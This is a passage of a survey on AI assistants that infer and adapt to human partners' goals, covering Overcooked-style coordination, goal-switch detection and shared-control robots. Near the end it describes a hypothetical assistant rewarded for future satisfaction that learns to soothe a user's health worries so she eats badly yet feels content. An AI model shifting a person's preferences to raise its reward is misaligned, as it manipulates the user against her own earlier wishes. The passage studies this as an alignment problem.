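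They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The models that combined imitation and planning produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-driven models produced the worst. This counts against relying on rationality alone, and against copying people without giving the copy a goal. It doesn't settle whether varied artificial partners would have been enough, because none of the assistants trained with a pool of them. Every partner in this comparison was a program, and real people later used only the assistant trained with the chosen model, so the study doesn't show how much worse they would have found the others.

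### How much the help was worth

The chosen model combined imitation and planning and drew on all 18 sessions. With it as the builder, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned to predict or imitate:

| Assistant | House finished | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
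| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order and after a practice round. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They found it much more helpful than the assistant that imitated an expert, though less helpful than a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

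These results show that a human model made from only 18 sessions can be good enough to train a useful assistant, even when real people differ from it. They are weaker evidence about how AssistanceZero compares with the way companies train language models. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the best performance from it. Its training also corresponds only to the first stage of the usual process. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

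Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run a full comparison with that method. More than half of an assistant's actions in the game are usually movements, and they saw no clear way for people to judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up. They argue that imitation alone often comes close to the full process for language models, but that may not be true of building houses. They also outline a version of their own method for language models, in which a second language model plays a user with a hidden task. This version would also need a good model of people, including how they explain what they want and react to the answers.

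## How much can be learned from a few examples?

A good model of people in general gives an assistant little information about the particular person it is helping. Some researchers want the assistant to learn about that person through few-shot adaptation, which means watching a new partner for a few actions or games and then adjusting its behaviour to suit them. Others hope that the varied practice described in the fourth view will make this unnecessary.

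*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that training one agent to respond to a whole pool of partners tends to produce a static, general policy that adapts poorly to new partners. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) proves that an assistant with one fixed rule can do arbitrarily worse than one that knows what type of user it has. But the proof covers only rules that use nothing except the present state. Many general policies are networks with a memory, and some, including the one from Cross-Environment Co-Play, learn to track a partner's skill during play. It is therefore still unclear whether an assistant needs a special method for adapting, or whether a network with a memory can learn to adapt well enough through ordinary training.

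### What one observation is worth

Suppose there are two equally common types of partner, and the assistant wants to be 95 percent sure which type it has. It must raise the odds in favour of one type from 1:1 to 19:1. At one point in the task, the first type goes left with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Each move left multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each move right divides them by 1.5.

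A partner of the first type goes left six times in ten. Ten typical observations therefore multiply the odds by 1.5 six times and divide them by 1.5 four times, a net gain of two multiplications. Reaching 19 to 1 takes about 7.3 multiplications, so the assistant needs about 36 observations. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, each observation changes the odds by a factor of nine, and about two are enough. More generally,

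observations needed ≈ log (target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ average change in the log odds per observation

The prior sets the starting odds. In the 0.6 and 0.4 case, an assistant that starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the right type needs about 19 observations, while one that starts at 19 to 1 against it needs about 73. The near-rational prior that Fern and colleagues gave their assistant reduces the number of observations needed because it supplies most of a user model before the user acts.

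The other part of the formula depends on which situations the assistant sees. Suppose that in one situation out of twenty, one type takes a certain action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and that the two types behave identically in the rest. An assistant that only watches will need more than 30 observations. If it can create the informative situation, for example by leaving a pot for its partner to fill, two observations may be enough.

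An assistant that can't wait for more observations has to accept some mistakes. If it chooses the more likely type after three, it will be wrong about 35 percent of the time in the 0.6 and 0.4 case, and about 3 percent of the time in the 0.9 and 0.1 case.

### Choosing among stored responses

AdaptPool, an early method by Ghosh and colleagues, prepares its responses in advance. The designer picks a range of user types, then computes and stores the best way to help each one. During use, the assistant estimates the user's type from their actions and follows the stored response for the nearest type. It needs no reward signal while doing this, which suits a virtual assistant whose users don't score its work.

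The test was a small grid with two kinds of fruit, each worth between −1 and +1 to a simulated user. The best fixed policies stayed away from both fruits and from the user, which avoided harm but gave no help to users who liked the fruit. AdaptPool did much better, especially in the worst case across 441 types of user. However, it revised its estimate only after each 500-step game, and the researchers followed it for 1,000 games, so it adapted using many examples.

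Ghosh and colleagues also prove a limit on what the assistant loses by responding to a slightly wrong type:

reward lost ≤ εαR ÷ (1 − γ) + I√(2βε)R ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the distance between the true type and the type the assistant responds to, and R is the largest reward in one step. α and β measure how quickly rewards and user behaviour change with type, I measures how much the user's actions affect the assistant's situation, and γ is the discount factor. Storing more types and estimating the type more accurately both reduce ε. But the limit is very loose. With γ at 0.99, as in the test, and I and β at 1, ε would have to be below about 1/2,000,000 to keep the second term under a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The assistant did well because the task was much easier than the worst case.

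### Watching first, then helping

In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021), a simulated agent has to reach one of four goals in a grid with a wall. The assistant sees only 16 of the agent's steps, the first four from each of four episodes with different layouts. It then makes one decision, whether to open a shortcut through the wall for a small penalty.

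The assistant condenses what it saw into two numbers and uses them in its decision. It can learn to do this entirely from the reward for helping, or it can first practise on recordings of unassisted agents by predicting their next moves or their goals. Such recordings are often easier to collect than interactions.

| Assistant | Average return |
|---|---|
| Never opens the wall | −5.85 |
| Always opens the wall | −5.19 |
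| Decides from the layout alone | −4.82 |
| Also watches the agent | −4.66 |
| Also watches, after practice on recordings | −4.59 |
| Knows the goal | −4.48 |

Always opening the wall is the better of the two simple rules. A good general policy that never watched the agent achieved about half of the possible improvement over that rule, and an assistant that practised beforehand and then watched the agent achieved about 85 percent. Predicting moves was as useful as predicting goals, so the recordings didn't need labels. But there were only four types of agent, one for each goal, so the assistant only had to recognise a type it had practised with.

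### Learning how to learn from a partner

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant together with a second program that stood in for the person. The pair had ten steps to collect objects from a grid, with +1 for each object of the right kind and −1 for each of the wrong kind. The right kind changed from game to game, and only the stand-in could see which it was. The assistant started each game with an empty memory, so it had to infer the right kind within the ten steps.

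In one version, the stand-in lost 0.4 points for every move it made. The pair scored 3.6. A stand-in working alone scored 1.2, and the pair scored 2.0 when the assistant had no memory and 4.0 when it could see the target. The stand-in did very little, and the assistant sometimes inferred the target because the stand-in stayed still. In another version, each player could see only the neighbouring squares. The assistant learned to ask a sort of question by moving into the stand-in's view, and the stand-in answered by stepping toward the object only if it was the right kind.

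The assistant learned quickly within each game because it had practised so much. The version that people later tried had played about four million practice games.

### The cost of a wrong first guess

Ten people took the stand-in's place. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with the assistant. The gain was significant but smaller than that of the stand-in, which scored 4.6 with the assistant. Woodward and colleagues traced the difference to the 12 percent of games in which the assistant collected only the wrong kind of object. In the other games, people averaged 4.7.

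These averages imply that the average score was roughly half a point when the assistant guessed wrong. Compared with working alone, a correct guess therefore gained about 0.9 points and a wrong one lost more than three. At those rates, people would be better off without the assistant if it guessed wrong in more than about a fifth of games.

Woodward and colleagues attribute the mistakes to how closely the assistant and the stand-in had adapted to each other. In one experiment, each pair always made its first move in the same direction, but that direction varied between pairs. An assistant trained this way can mistake a person's ordinary move for a signal that the person never learned. They suggest training the assistant with a population of partners, as later methods do.

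### Searching a space of strategies

TALENTS combines a varied pool of partners with explicit guesses about the current one. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, and a longer paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), tests it further. Preparation has three steps:

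1. Record games between artificial agents, and train a network like Liang and colleagues' to turn each player's behaviour into a short list of numbers.
2. Group similar lists into clusters, each of which represents one type of partner.
3. Generate practice partners from each cluster, and train the assistant with them while telling it which cluster its partner comes from.

With a new partner, the assistant has to work out the cluster for itself. Each cluster predicts the partner's next action and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted. In the simplest setting, the update is

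new weight of a type = (1 − α) × (its weight after Bayes' rule) + α ÷ (number of types)

The assistant then responds to the type with the most weight. The second term, called fixed share, gives every type a small minimum weight. With four types and α at 0.04, no weight can fall below 0.01, so the assistant can switch to another type fairly quickly, much as it can with a belief update that allows for goal switches. When researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this term kept responding to the first partner's type and earned less in the second half.

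The longer paper compares TALENTS with an agent trained as a single best response to the same pool of partners. Both agents were tested with new partners who had varied preferences, such as liking to wash dishes. The paper makes this comparison for two training pools, one from fictitious co-play and one made up of partners with the same general kind of preferences as those in the test.

| Kitchen | TALENTS, fictitious co-play pool | Single response, fictitious co-play pool | TALENTS, preference pool | Single response, preference pool |
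|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 710 | 427 | 842 | 470 |
| Hallway | 636 | 366 | 643 | 454 |
| Ring | 596 | 289 | 648 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 34 | 56 | 57 | 79 |

TALENTS had a clear lead in the first two kitchens. In the ring, a better pool helped about as much as adaptation, raising the single-response agent's score from 289 to 640, close to that of TALENTS. In Forced Coordination, the single-response agent beat TALENTS with both pools. The paper's explanation is that this kitchen divides the work so clearly that there is little to adapt to, and that TALENTS learned the basic job less well because it spent much of its practice with unskilled partners.

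The size of TALENTS's advantage also depends on how strong the single-response agent is. In the shorter paper's ring kitchen, that agent averaged 90 across three kinds of training pool, while TALENTS scored 547. In the longer paper, the agent averaged about 420 and TALENTS scored about 600. The setups were not identical, but the lead shrank mainly because the single-response agent improved.

The researchers also tested TALENTS with 119 participants, who scored significantly higher with it than with the single-response agent or an agent trained by Liang and colleagues' generative method. They also rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the single-response agent.

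### Reading the past games directly

The assistant in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It takes its partner's past games as input and doesn't use types. The team created 36 simulated cooks, each with hidden preferences like those in Yu and colleagues' method, and trained a well-matched partner for each one. The transformer then read up to five of a pair's games and learned to predict what the well-matched partner would do in a given situation.

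With a new partner, CooT starts with no games in its input. Each finished game is added, and once there are five, the newest replaces the oldest. The network never changes, but CooT's play improved over about the first 15 games.

These are CooT's average scores with new simulated partners, compared with those of two other agents. One follows Yu and colleagues' method and learns a single response to a varied pool of partners. The other imitates the same well-matched partners as CooT but uses information from only the current game.

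| Kitchen | CooT | Single response to a pool | Imitation, current game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129 | 134 | 106 |
| Coordination Ring | 38 | 41 | 28 |
| Ring with several recipes | 46 | 29 | 22 |
| Counter Circuit | 28 | 21 | 15 |
| Bothway Coordination | 102 | 55 | 94 |
| Average | 69 | 56 | 53 |

CooT has the best average score, but about three quarters of its lead over the single-response agent comes from Bothway Coordination. The plain imitator scored nearly as well there without seeing any earlier games, so most of that lead probably comes from copying good partners rather than adapting. The ring with several recipes is better evidence for adaptation. Partners there may want different dishes, so the best response depends more on who the partner is, and CooT scored about 50% more than any rival. In the ordinary ring and in Asymmetric Advantages, a good general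 policy did about as well as CooT.

Adding a way to adapt can also make an agent worse. Wang and colleagues tested two other methods that condense recent games into a short code and feed it to the policy. Agents using these methods averaged 40 and 36, while the single-response agent, which received no code, averaged 56. The researchers suspect that the code captured the wrong details and became misleading with unfamiliar partners. Retraining the single-response agent on its games with each new partner made almost no difference, because that kind of learning usually needs thousands of games.

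CooT's performance improved as it was given more past games, up to five, and then declined, probably because older games no longer reflected how the partner was playing. When the researchers suddenly swapped the partner, CooT took at most six games to recover, about as long as the old partner's games take to drop out of the input.

Thirty-six people also played eight rounds with each of four agents in the ordinary ring kitchen. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next-best agent, and half of them named CooT as the best partner. CooT had shown no advantage in this kitchen when its partners were programs.

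### What the partner is able to do

TALENTS and CooT learn about a partner's behaviour in one kitchen, which may be of little use in another task. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) try to learn what a partner is able to do, so that the knowledge carries over to other tasks. Someone who always leaves the bulky objects to the robot may be choosing to, or may be unable to lift them. If they are unable to, the robot should plan differently in every future task that involves lifting.

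Their method describes the partner as a list of abilities, each present or absent. After every task, the assistant

1. draws 500 possible lists at random;
2. plans how the pair would have done the task if each list were true;
3. keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened;
4. credits the partner with each ability that appears in more than half of the lists it has kept so far.

The method doesn't require a pool of training partners, but the goal of each task must be known. In a simulated household with 20 abilities, its estimates of the simulated person's abilities were almost entirely correct after five tasks. At first, the person had to correct about 75 percent of the assistant's actions. This fell below 30 percent for a person with most of the abilities and below 5 percent for a person with few.

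The results in Overcooked were less impressive. After five tasks, the assistant was still wrong about nearly a fifth of the ten abilities. It gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but with two of the three types of partner it needed about as many corrections as before. The assistant can know what a partner is able to do and still not know which of several equally good plans they will follow.

Human play was harder still to interpret. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people who had to play without certain abilities. People rarely followed the plan the assistant had computed, so it rejected almost every list, including correct ones. An improved version compared each game with up to 50 plans per list. For people who couldn't pick up any of the three vegetables, this reduced the share of abilities the assistant got wrong from 49 to 29 percent. But an assistant that assumed they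 could do everything would have been wrong about three abilities out of ten, or 30 percent. On this evidence, an assistant can learn from five tasks what a well-planned program can do, but very little about what a person can do.

### Partners outside the training range

All of these methods recognise some kinds of partner more easily than others, and a truly unfamiliar partner may fit none of those kinds. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* argues that with such a partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the most similar type it knows. But the guarantee behind this claim covers only how well the assistant predicts the partner's actions. A type can predict an unfamiliar partner's actions fairly well and still lead the assistant to give the wrong help. The paper also concedes that TALENTS can generalise only to partners who behave much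 like those in its training data.

General policies have the same weakness. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested agents with new partners, some made by the same procedure as their training partners and some by other procedures. An agent trained with fictitious co-play scored 48 points lower with the second group, and one trained with another population method scored 35 points lower. An agent trained with partners that had human-like mental limits scored 203 with the first group and 267 with the second. But in comparisons limited to partners made by procedures new to both agents being compared, it did no better than either population-trained agent, so its higher score may only mean that the second group was easier to play with.

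### When the partner is adapting too

If both partners wait to see what the other will do, neither learns anything. Sriraman and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated factory, where two adaptive agents kept repeating noncommittal actions. Agents usually train with partners that each stick to one convention, so they learn to follow and aren't prepared for a partner that is also waiting.

The ConventionPlay method adds practice partners that can follow several conventions but not all. The trained agent deliberately tests its partner by first trying a more valuable convention, and gives way if the partner doesn't follow. In a matching game of 20 rounds, with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, the agent held out for three to six rounds, while most other agents gave way within three.

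When some conventions were worth more than others, this probing lowered scores by up to 5 percent with partners who couldn't adapt and raised them by 10 to 50 percent with partners who could. In the version of the factory where every convention had a different value, ConventionPlay scored 54 out of 100 with partly adaptive partners, and the next best method scored 14. When all conventions were worth the same, the advantage disappeared in two of the three games. Even with the smallest gain and the largest loss, probing would raise the average score if more than about a third of partners could adapt. People often can, but all the partners in these tests were programs, so the tests couldn't measure whether people would get annoyed with an assistant that keeps trying to do things its own way.

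## Can the assistant notice that the goal has changed?

An assistant that treats the goal as fixed is slow to notice a change of plan, such as the earlier switch from salad to parfait. Suppose its probability for parfait has fallen to 1 percent when the cook switches dishes without saying so. The next two actions each have a probability of 0.5 for someone making a parfait and 0.1 for someone making a salad, so each multiplies the odds of parfait by five. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99 after the first action and 25:99 after the second, which correspond to probabilities of about 5 percent and 20 percent.

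The calculation is right, but it considers only two possibilities, that the cook has wanted a salad from the start or has wanted a parfait from the start. Someone who had always wanted a parfait is very unlikely to have begun with lettuce, so the early actions continue to count against parfait. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that the cook switched from salad to parfait, which is what happened.

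### Leaving room for a switch

A small addition fixes this. Before each update, the assistant moves some probability from each goal to the others, in case the person has switched since the last action. If it assumes a 10 percent chance of a switch per step, its belief in parfait just before the first new action is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108

and Bayes' rule then gives

(0.5 × 0.108) ÷ (0.5 × 0.108 + 0.1 × 0.892) = 0.38

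The second action raises the belief to 77 percent. The result depends on how likely the assistant thinks a switch is:

| Assumed chance of a switch per step | Belief in parfait after one action | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed goal) | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| 1% | 9% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 38% | 77% | 93% |

However, a slip can look like a change of mind. Suppose the cook still wants a salad but takes the wrong jar by mistake. With the 10 percent setting, the belief in parfait jumps to 38 percent, just as it does after a real switch, because the assistant has seen the same thing in both cases. If the next action clearly favours salad, the belief falls to 12 percent, whereas the fixed-goal update would be back at 1 percent. An assistant that helps only when it is at least 80 percent sure would pause for one turn after the slip. That is a small loss if slips are rare and missing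 a real switch does a lot of harm, but a larger one if the cook is clumsy and never changes plans.

The assistant is also less certain of the goal. If every action favours salad by five to one, the probability of parfait approaches zero under the fixed-goal update but never falls below about 3 percent under the 10 percent setting.

### Steering a robot arm

Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, applied this method, recursive Bayesian filtering, to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot adds its own movement to the person's, so it needs to know which object they are reaching for. The update is

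new belief in goal g ∝ P(observation given g) × sum over earlier goals h of [P(g now, given h before) × old belief in h]

At each step, the person keeps the same goal with probability 1 − Δ and otherwise switches to one of the other goals, each equally likely. Setting Δ to zero gives the fixed-goal update. With n goals and Δ set to (n − 1)/n, the person picks uniformly at random from all the goals every time, so the past gives no information about the current goal. Jain and Argall set Δ to 0.1 and left the effect of other values for later work.

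The right value of Δ depends on the task. A value of 0.1 implies a switch every ten steps on average, which could be a minute of cooking but only a second for a program that reads a joystick ten times a second. The number of goals matters too. With 30 dishes, a switch to any particular one of the other 29 has only about a third of a percent chance per step, so the assistant would recognise it more slowly than in the two-dish example.

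Jain and Argall compared their filter with an older method that took into account the whole path so far but did not allow for changes of target. Twelve people who had never operated a robot arm tried four tasks, and changed their target midway in one trial of each. After a change, the older method was often confidently wrong, and the filter did significantly better on a measure that penalises confident errors. The two did not differ significantly in how often their best guess was right. The older method generally started giving the right help sooner, and the filter's help came later when the target had changed.

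People finished faster with the filter than without it, even allowing for that delay. But they did all the unassisted trials first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The same participants also watched recordings of the moving arm and guessed its target. Both the participants and the programs were right less often when the target changed midway. The filter was right more often than the people, who tended to say "not sure" in cases where the filter picked a target.

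*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) found a similar contrast with a moving target that headed for three places in turn. Methods that assumed a fixed goal failed to react to the first change, while those that allowed for switches recovered quickly. *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) instead uses only a recent window of observations, so evidence about an abandoned goal eventually drops out. If the window holds four actions and each favours one dish over another by five to one, the odds are even two actions after a switch. After a third action, the new dish is 25 times as likely as the old one. However, a short window also discards evidence that is still useful.

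### Which past actions still count

When a person changes plans, some earlier work is usually still useful. *I've Changed My Mind*, by Ghose and colleagues, describes a mason and a robot who are laying bricks when rain forces the crew indoors to put up drywall. The crew can still use the water the robot has already brought to rinse tools, but it doesn't need more mortar. The paper's method therefore tries to work out when the goal changed and which earlier actions belong to the new goal.

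The robot has a list of possible dishes and a store of many, though not all, of the ways to make each. It then works as follows:

1. It keeps several candidate subsets of the person's past actions. Each subset is a guess about which actions belong to the current goal, and the robot adds every new action to all of them.
2. After each action, it checks whether any candidate still fits a dish, meaning that some stored way of making the dish includes all the actions in the subset. The order doesn't matter.
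3. If at least one candidate fits, the robot assumes that the goal is the same. If none does, it declares a switch.
4. After a switch, it ranks the past actions by how many of the stored recipes use them. It drops the least widely used first and looks for subsets that fit a dish together with the latest action. It keeps up to three of these as its new candidates.

Suppose a cook fetches berries, turns on the blender and then pours yogurt into a glass. If no dish on the list involves all three actions, the robot concludes that the cook has changed dishes. Few recipes use a blender but many use berries, so it disregards the blender step first. The berries and the glass of yogurt fit a fruit parfait, so the robot continues with that dish and doesn't treat the berries as a mistake.

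Unlike the filter, this test needs only one contradictory action to detect a switch, whether the cook has spent three turns on the smoothie or ten. But the robot can't detect a switch while the cook's actions still fit the old dish, and a single mistake by the cook can trigger a false alarm. The robot can correct the false alarm by dropping the mistaken action the next time it sorts through earlier actions.

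Once the robot knows that the old goal is gone, it still has to find the new one. Ghose and colleagues have it encourage an informative action rather than wait for one. The robot counts how many of the remaining dishes each possible action would help with. It then simulates sequences of turns, three actions ahead, and prefers those in which its own actions help with the most dishes. It adds up the scores over all its candidate subsets, so an action that is useful under several guesses about the past scores highest.

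For example, if four dishes are still possible, and all of them need a glass but only one needs oats, the robot fetches the glass. Nobody can repeat an action in this kitchen, so the person has to do something else, which is likely to be more specific to their dish. The robot thus learns about the goal by doing the work that is least likely to be wasted. This depends on strict turn-taking, in which neither partner may wait. A real cook could pause and let the robot continue.

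### Thirty recipes and 870 changes of plan

Ghose and colleagues tested all 870 ordered pairs of different dishes from their 30 recipes, with one dish as the first goal and the other as the second, and ran each pair three times. The combined task took an average of 28.7 steps when the simulated cook made no mistakes. One type of cook never changed goals, a second changed once at a random point, and a third also changed once but had a 10 percent chance of a mistake at every step. With about 14 turns per task, the third type would typically make one or two mistakes.

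The researchers mainly compared the new method with Jain and Argall's filter, which they adapted to the kitchen. When the goal changed, the new method identified the second dish sooner, made its last wrong guess earlier and was right for more of the task. This held for both the accurate and the error-prone cook, and the method added few extra steps. When the goal never changed, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task. Two other methods, which act to reveal the goal but assume that it is fixed, did worse after the goal changed.

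These results show that the new method as a whole works in this kitchen, but not which part of it is responsible. The filter only observed, while the new method also chose actions that would lead the cook to reveal the goal. The filter also inferred the cook's intentions from the latest action and a running belief, with no record of which ingredients were already out. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian methods don't have to be passive. A filter that tracked past actions and also acted to reveal the goal might close much of the gap.

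They also tried both methods on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook started a berry smoothie and changed to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change when yogurt went into the glass, and the robot then helped by fetching oatmeal and adding fruit. The filter struggled until the last step. This was one planned switch by someone who knew the system, so it shows that the method can run on a robot, but not how well it would work with people in general. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose and colleagues went back to assuming that a person keeps one goal throughout the task.

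### When an assistant learns to do nothing

The methods so far use hand-designed rules for goal changes. *ColorGrid* (2025) instead tests whether an assistant can learn to follow a changing goal by trial and error. Two players move around a 32-by-32 grid and collect blocks of three colours. One colour earns points for both players, and the other two lose points for both. The leader, who stands in for the person, knows which colour earns points, and the follower has to infer it.

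At each step, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the game redraws the right colour. A third of these draws repeat the old colour, so the chance of a switch is 2.08 percent per step, or about one switch every 48 steps. This usually gives the leader time to reach a block of the new colour. The changes don't depend on what the players do, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees for assistance games also require.

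The researchers trained followers with a form of PPO, the standard method that had also failed in Minecraft. What the followers learned depended on the average value of picking up a block at random:

| Right colour | Wrong colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | Collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | Often collect the right colour, with some mistakes |
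| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | Collect nothing |

All three followers did worse than a simple rule, which was to head for the nearest block of the colour the leader last collected. When the goal changes, the rule still targets the old colour until the leader picks up a block of the new one, but that single observation is enough to correct it. Inferring the goal is much easier here than in the kitchen, where an ingredient may fit a dozen dishes.

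The learned followers seem to have done poorly because they never learned to use the leader's behaviour at all, a problem that comes before keeping up with a changing goal. Their scores barely changed when the researchers set the chance of a switch at 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent per step, as would happen with a follower that collects nothing. If keeping up with switches had been the main difficulty, a colour that never changed should have been much easier to learn.

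Another experiment suggests that penalties for early mistakes can hinder learning. Even when both players knew the right colour, they ended training with an average score of −1.0, because they had learned to avoid blocks before finding out which ones were worth collecting. Phasing in the penalty for wrong blocks raised the score to 32.8, and adding training to predict the right colour raised it to 48.8. PPO had failed in Minecraft for much the same reason.

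The evidence is thin because the researchers chose to run many kinds of experiment instead of repeating a few. They compared the three followers using a single random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run, but averaged the copying rule's score over 100 seeds. They used three seeds for the experiment with the gradual penalty. Reinforcement learning results can differ a lot from one seed to the next, so the exact scores could change with more runs.

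### When real people change course

*GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) tested a switch detector on recordings of 20 people operating a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. Each person did five tasks, and in three of them an instruction partway through sent the person to a different place or object. The researchers wanted to keep the system's belief about the person's target from getting stuck on the first one, or from changing so readily that the robot's help swings back and forth between two targets.

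Their detector is a neural network that uses the last three seconds of motion to estimate whether the operator has just changed targets. It doesn't need to be told what the targets are. When evidence of a switch builds up, the system discounts its earlier estimates faster and gives more weight to targets that fit the current motion. In effect, the assumed chance of a switch rises when the motion suggests one, whereas Jain and Argall kept it constant.

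The detector learned from 175,000 simulated movements. A small language model chose the new target whenever the simulation called for a switch. On similar movements that it hadn't trained on, the detector caught 96.9 percent of changes of destination and 99.1 percent of changes of object within half a second. It raised about 1.6 false alarms per minute while the robot was driving and 0.15 while the arm was moving. If the driving rate held in ordinary use, an operator who changed destination once every ten minutes would get about 16 false alarms for each real change. Each false alarm only speeds up forgetting for a moment, so it does less harm than declaring a switch would.

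The benefit with human operators was much smaller than these detection rates suggest. The table shows how many seconds earlier, on average, the new version settled on the right target than the old one did. Negative numbers mean that it settled later.

| What changed during the task | Destination | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (picking up a cube) | +2.38 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (picking up a drill) | +0.18 | +0.49 |
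| The destination | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| The object | +0.30 | +0.68 |
| Both | −0.17 | 0.00 |

Only the gains of 2.38 and 0.68 seconds were statistically significant, and the larger one came in a task without a switch. When people changed destination, the detector made almost no difference. One likely reason is that, while the robot was driving, the old version already kept only a quarter of its evidence from motion at each update, which left little for the detector to clear.

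Contreras and colleagues also used 20 recordings of people operating a real robot arm. The new version settled on the right object 1.73 seconds earlier on average, but the median gain was only 0.14 seconds, so a few recordings account for most of the improvement. The "switch" in these recordings was the moment when the operator stopped surveying the table and reached for something, which is not really a change of mind. The system only analysed recordings, so no operator experienced a false alarm or had to push against help toward a target they had abandoned.

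In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave people live help from a robot arm that has no fixed list of goals. A language model proposes new goals as the scene changes, so "put food in the oven" can be added once the oven is open. The robot updates its estimate of the person's goal from their joystick movements, but never gives any goal a probability above 95 percent. With two goals, this cap keeps the odds against the less likely one at 19 to 1 or less. Even from 19 to 1, two actions that each favour that goal by five to one raise its probability to 57 percent.

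The robot also stops helping and returns full control if the person's movements point away from what every goal on its list would require. Even when it does help, its own movements get only a tenth of the weight, so the person can easily override an outdated guess about the goal.

Twelve people used the system for household tasks at a table. They finished about as fast as without help, but spent less time steering, and 11 of them liked it best of the four options they tried. Fu and colleagues did not measure how long the robot took to notice a change of goal, so the study can't separate the effect of the cap from that of the new proposals or the light touch. Participants were less happy with a rival system that commits to one goal and carries it out by itself. They had to keep overriding it until it guessed correctly, and one complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

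## What if the help changes what the person wants?

An assistant's help can itself change a person's goals, unlike in the cases so far, where goals changed for other reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget her earlier request and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should obey.

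Suppose the assistant's training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice may end up eating badly and feeling content, although she would have been horrified by this when she made her first request. "Serve the person's goal" could then mean serving either what she wanted at first or what she wants now.

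### People who are still finding out

Sometimes a person's behaviour changes only because they are learning. Someone may not know how much they like a kind of music until they have tried it. Giles and Chan (2020) found in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that an assistant can sometimes learn more from a person who is still learning than from someone whose habits have settled.

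The simplest example has two buttons. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the buttons are equivalent, so an assistant can't learn which fruit someone prefers from their choices if they already know this. A newcomer who doesn't know it tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to try the other button after getting the wrong one. An assistant that knows the person is learning can infer their preference from this behavior. When swaps are rare, the assistant can learn more from the experienced person's choices than from the newcomer's.

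Giles and Chan also used a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the assistant began by giving each a probability of 4 percent. When it wrongly treated a learner's behaviour as fixed, it still gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 percent after 181 demonstrations. The opposite mistake, treating settled behaviour as learning, was about as harmful. An assistant that correctly assumed the learner's behaviour was changing, but was somewhat wrong about how, usually did much better. All the learners were programs that followed textbook algorithms, so it is unclear how well these models fit real people.

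These learners still had a fixed preference for the assistant to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people are only learning what they like, an assistant can aim for what they would want if they were better informed. This doesn't work when the values themselves change, for example through drift or a deliberate decision, because the new values are no better informed than the old ones.

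### A model in which preferences can move

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases by adding a preference state, θ, to the Markov decision process. It covers anything that affects how the person judges what happens, including beliefs and emotions. An action by the assistant can change both the world and the person:

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The reward, R_θ(state, action, next state), depends on θ, so the same action can score well under one preference state and badly under another. In a hidden-goal problem, the assistant would know what to aim for if it could see the goal, but here an assistant that could see θ perfectly would still need a rule for which θ to use when scoring actions.

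Suppose an assistant makes someone's dinner on two evenings, and whatever it serves on the first becomes the person's favourite on the second. The person starts as a salad lover, who scores salad at 4, pizza at 2 and a burger at −5. A pizza lover scores pizza at 8 and the other dishes at 0. A burger lover scores a burger at 10 and the others at 0. The totals for three plans are:

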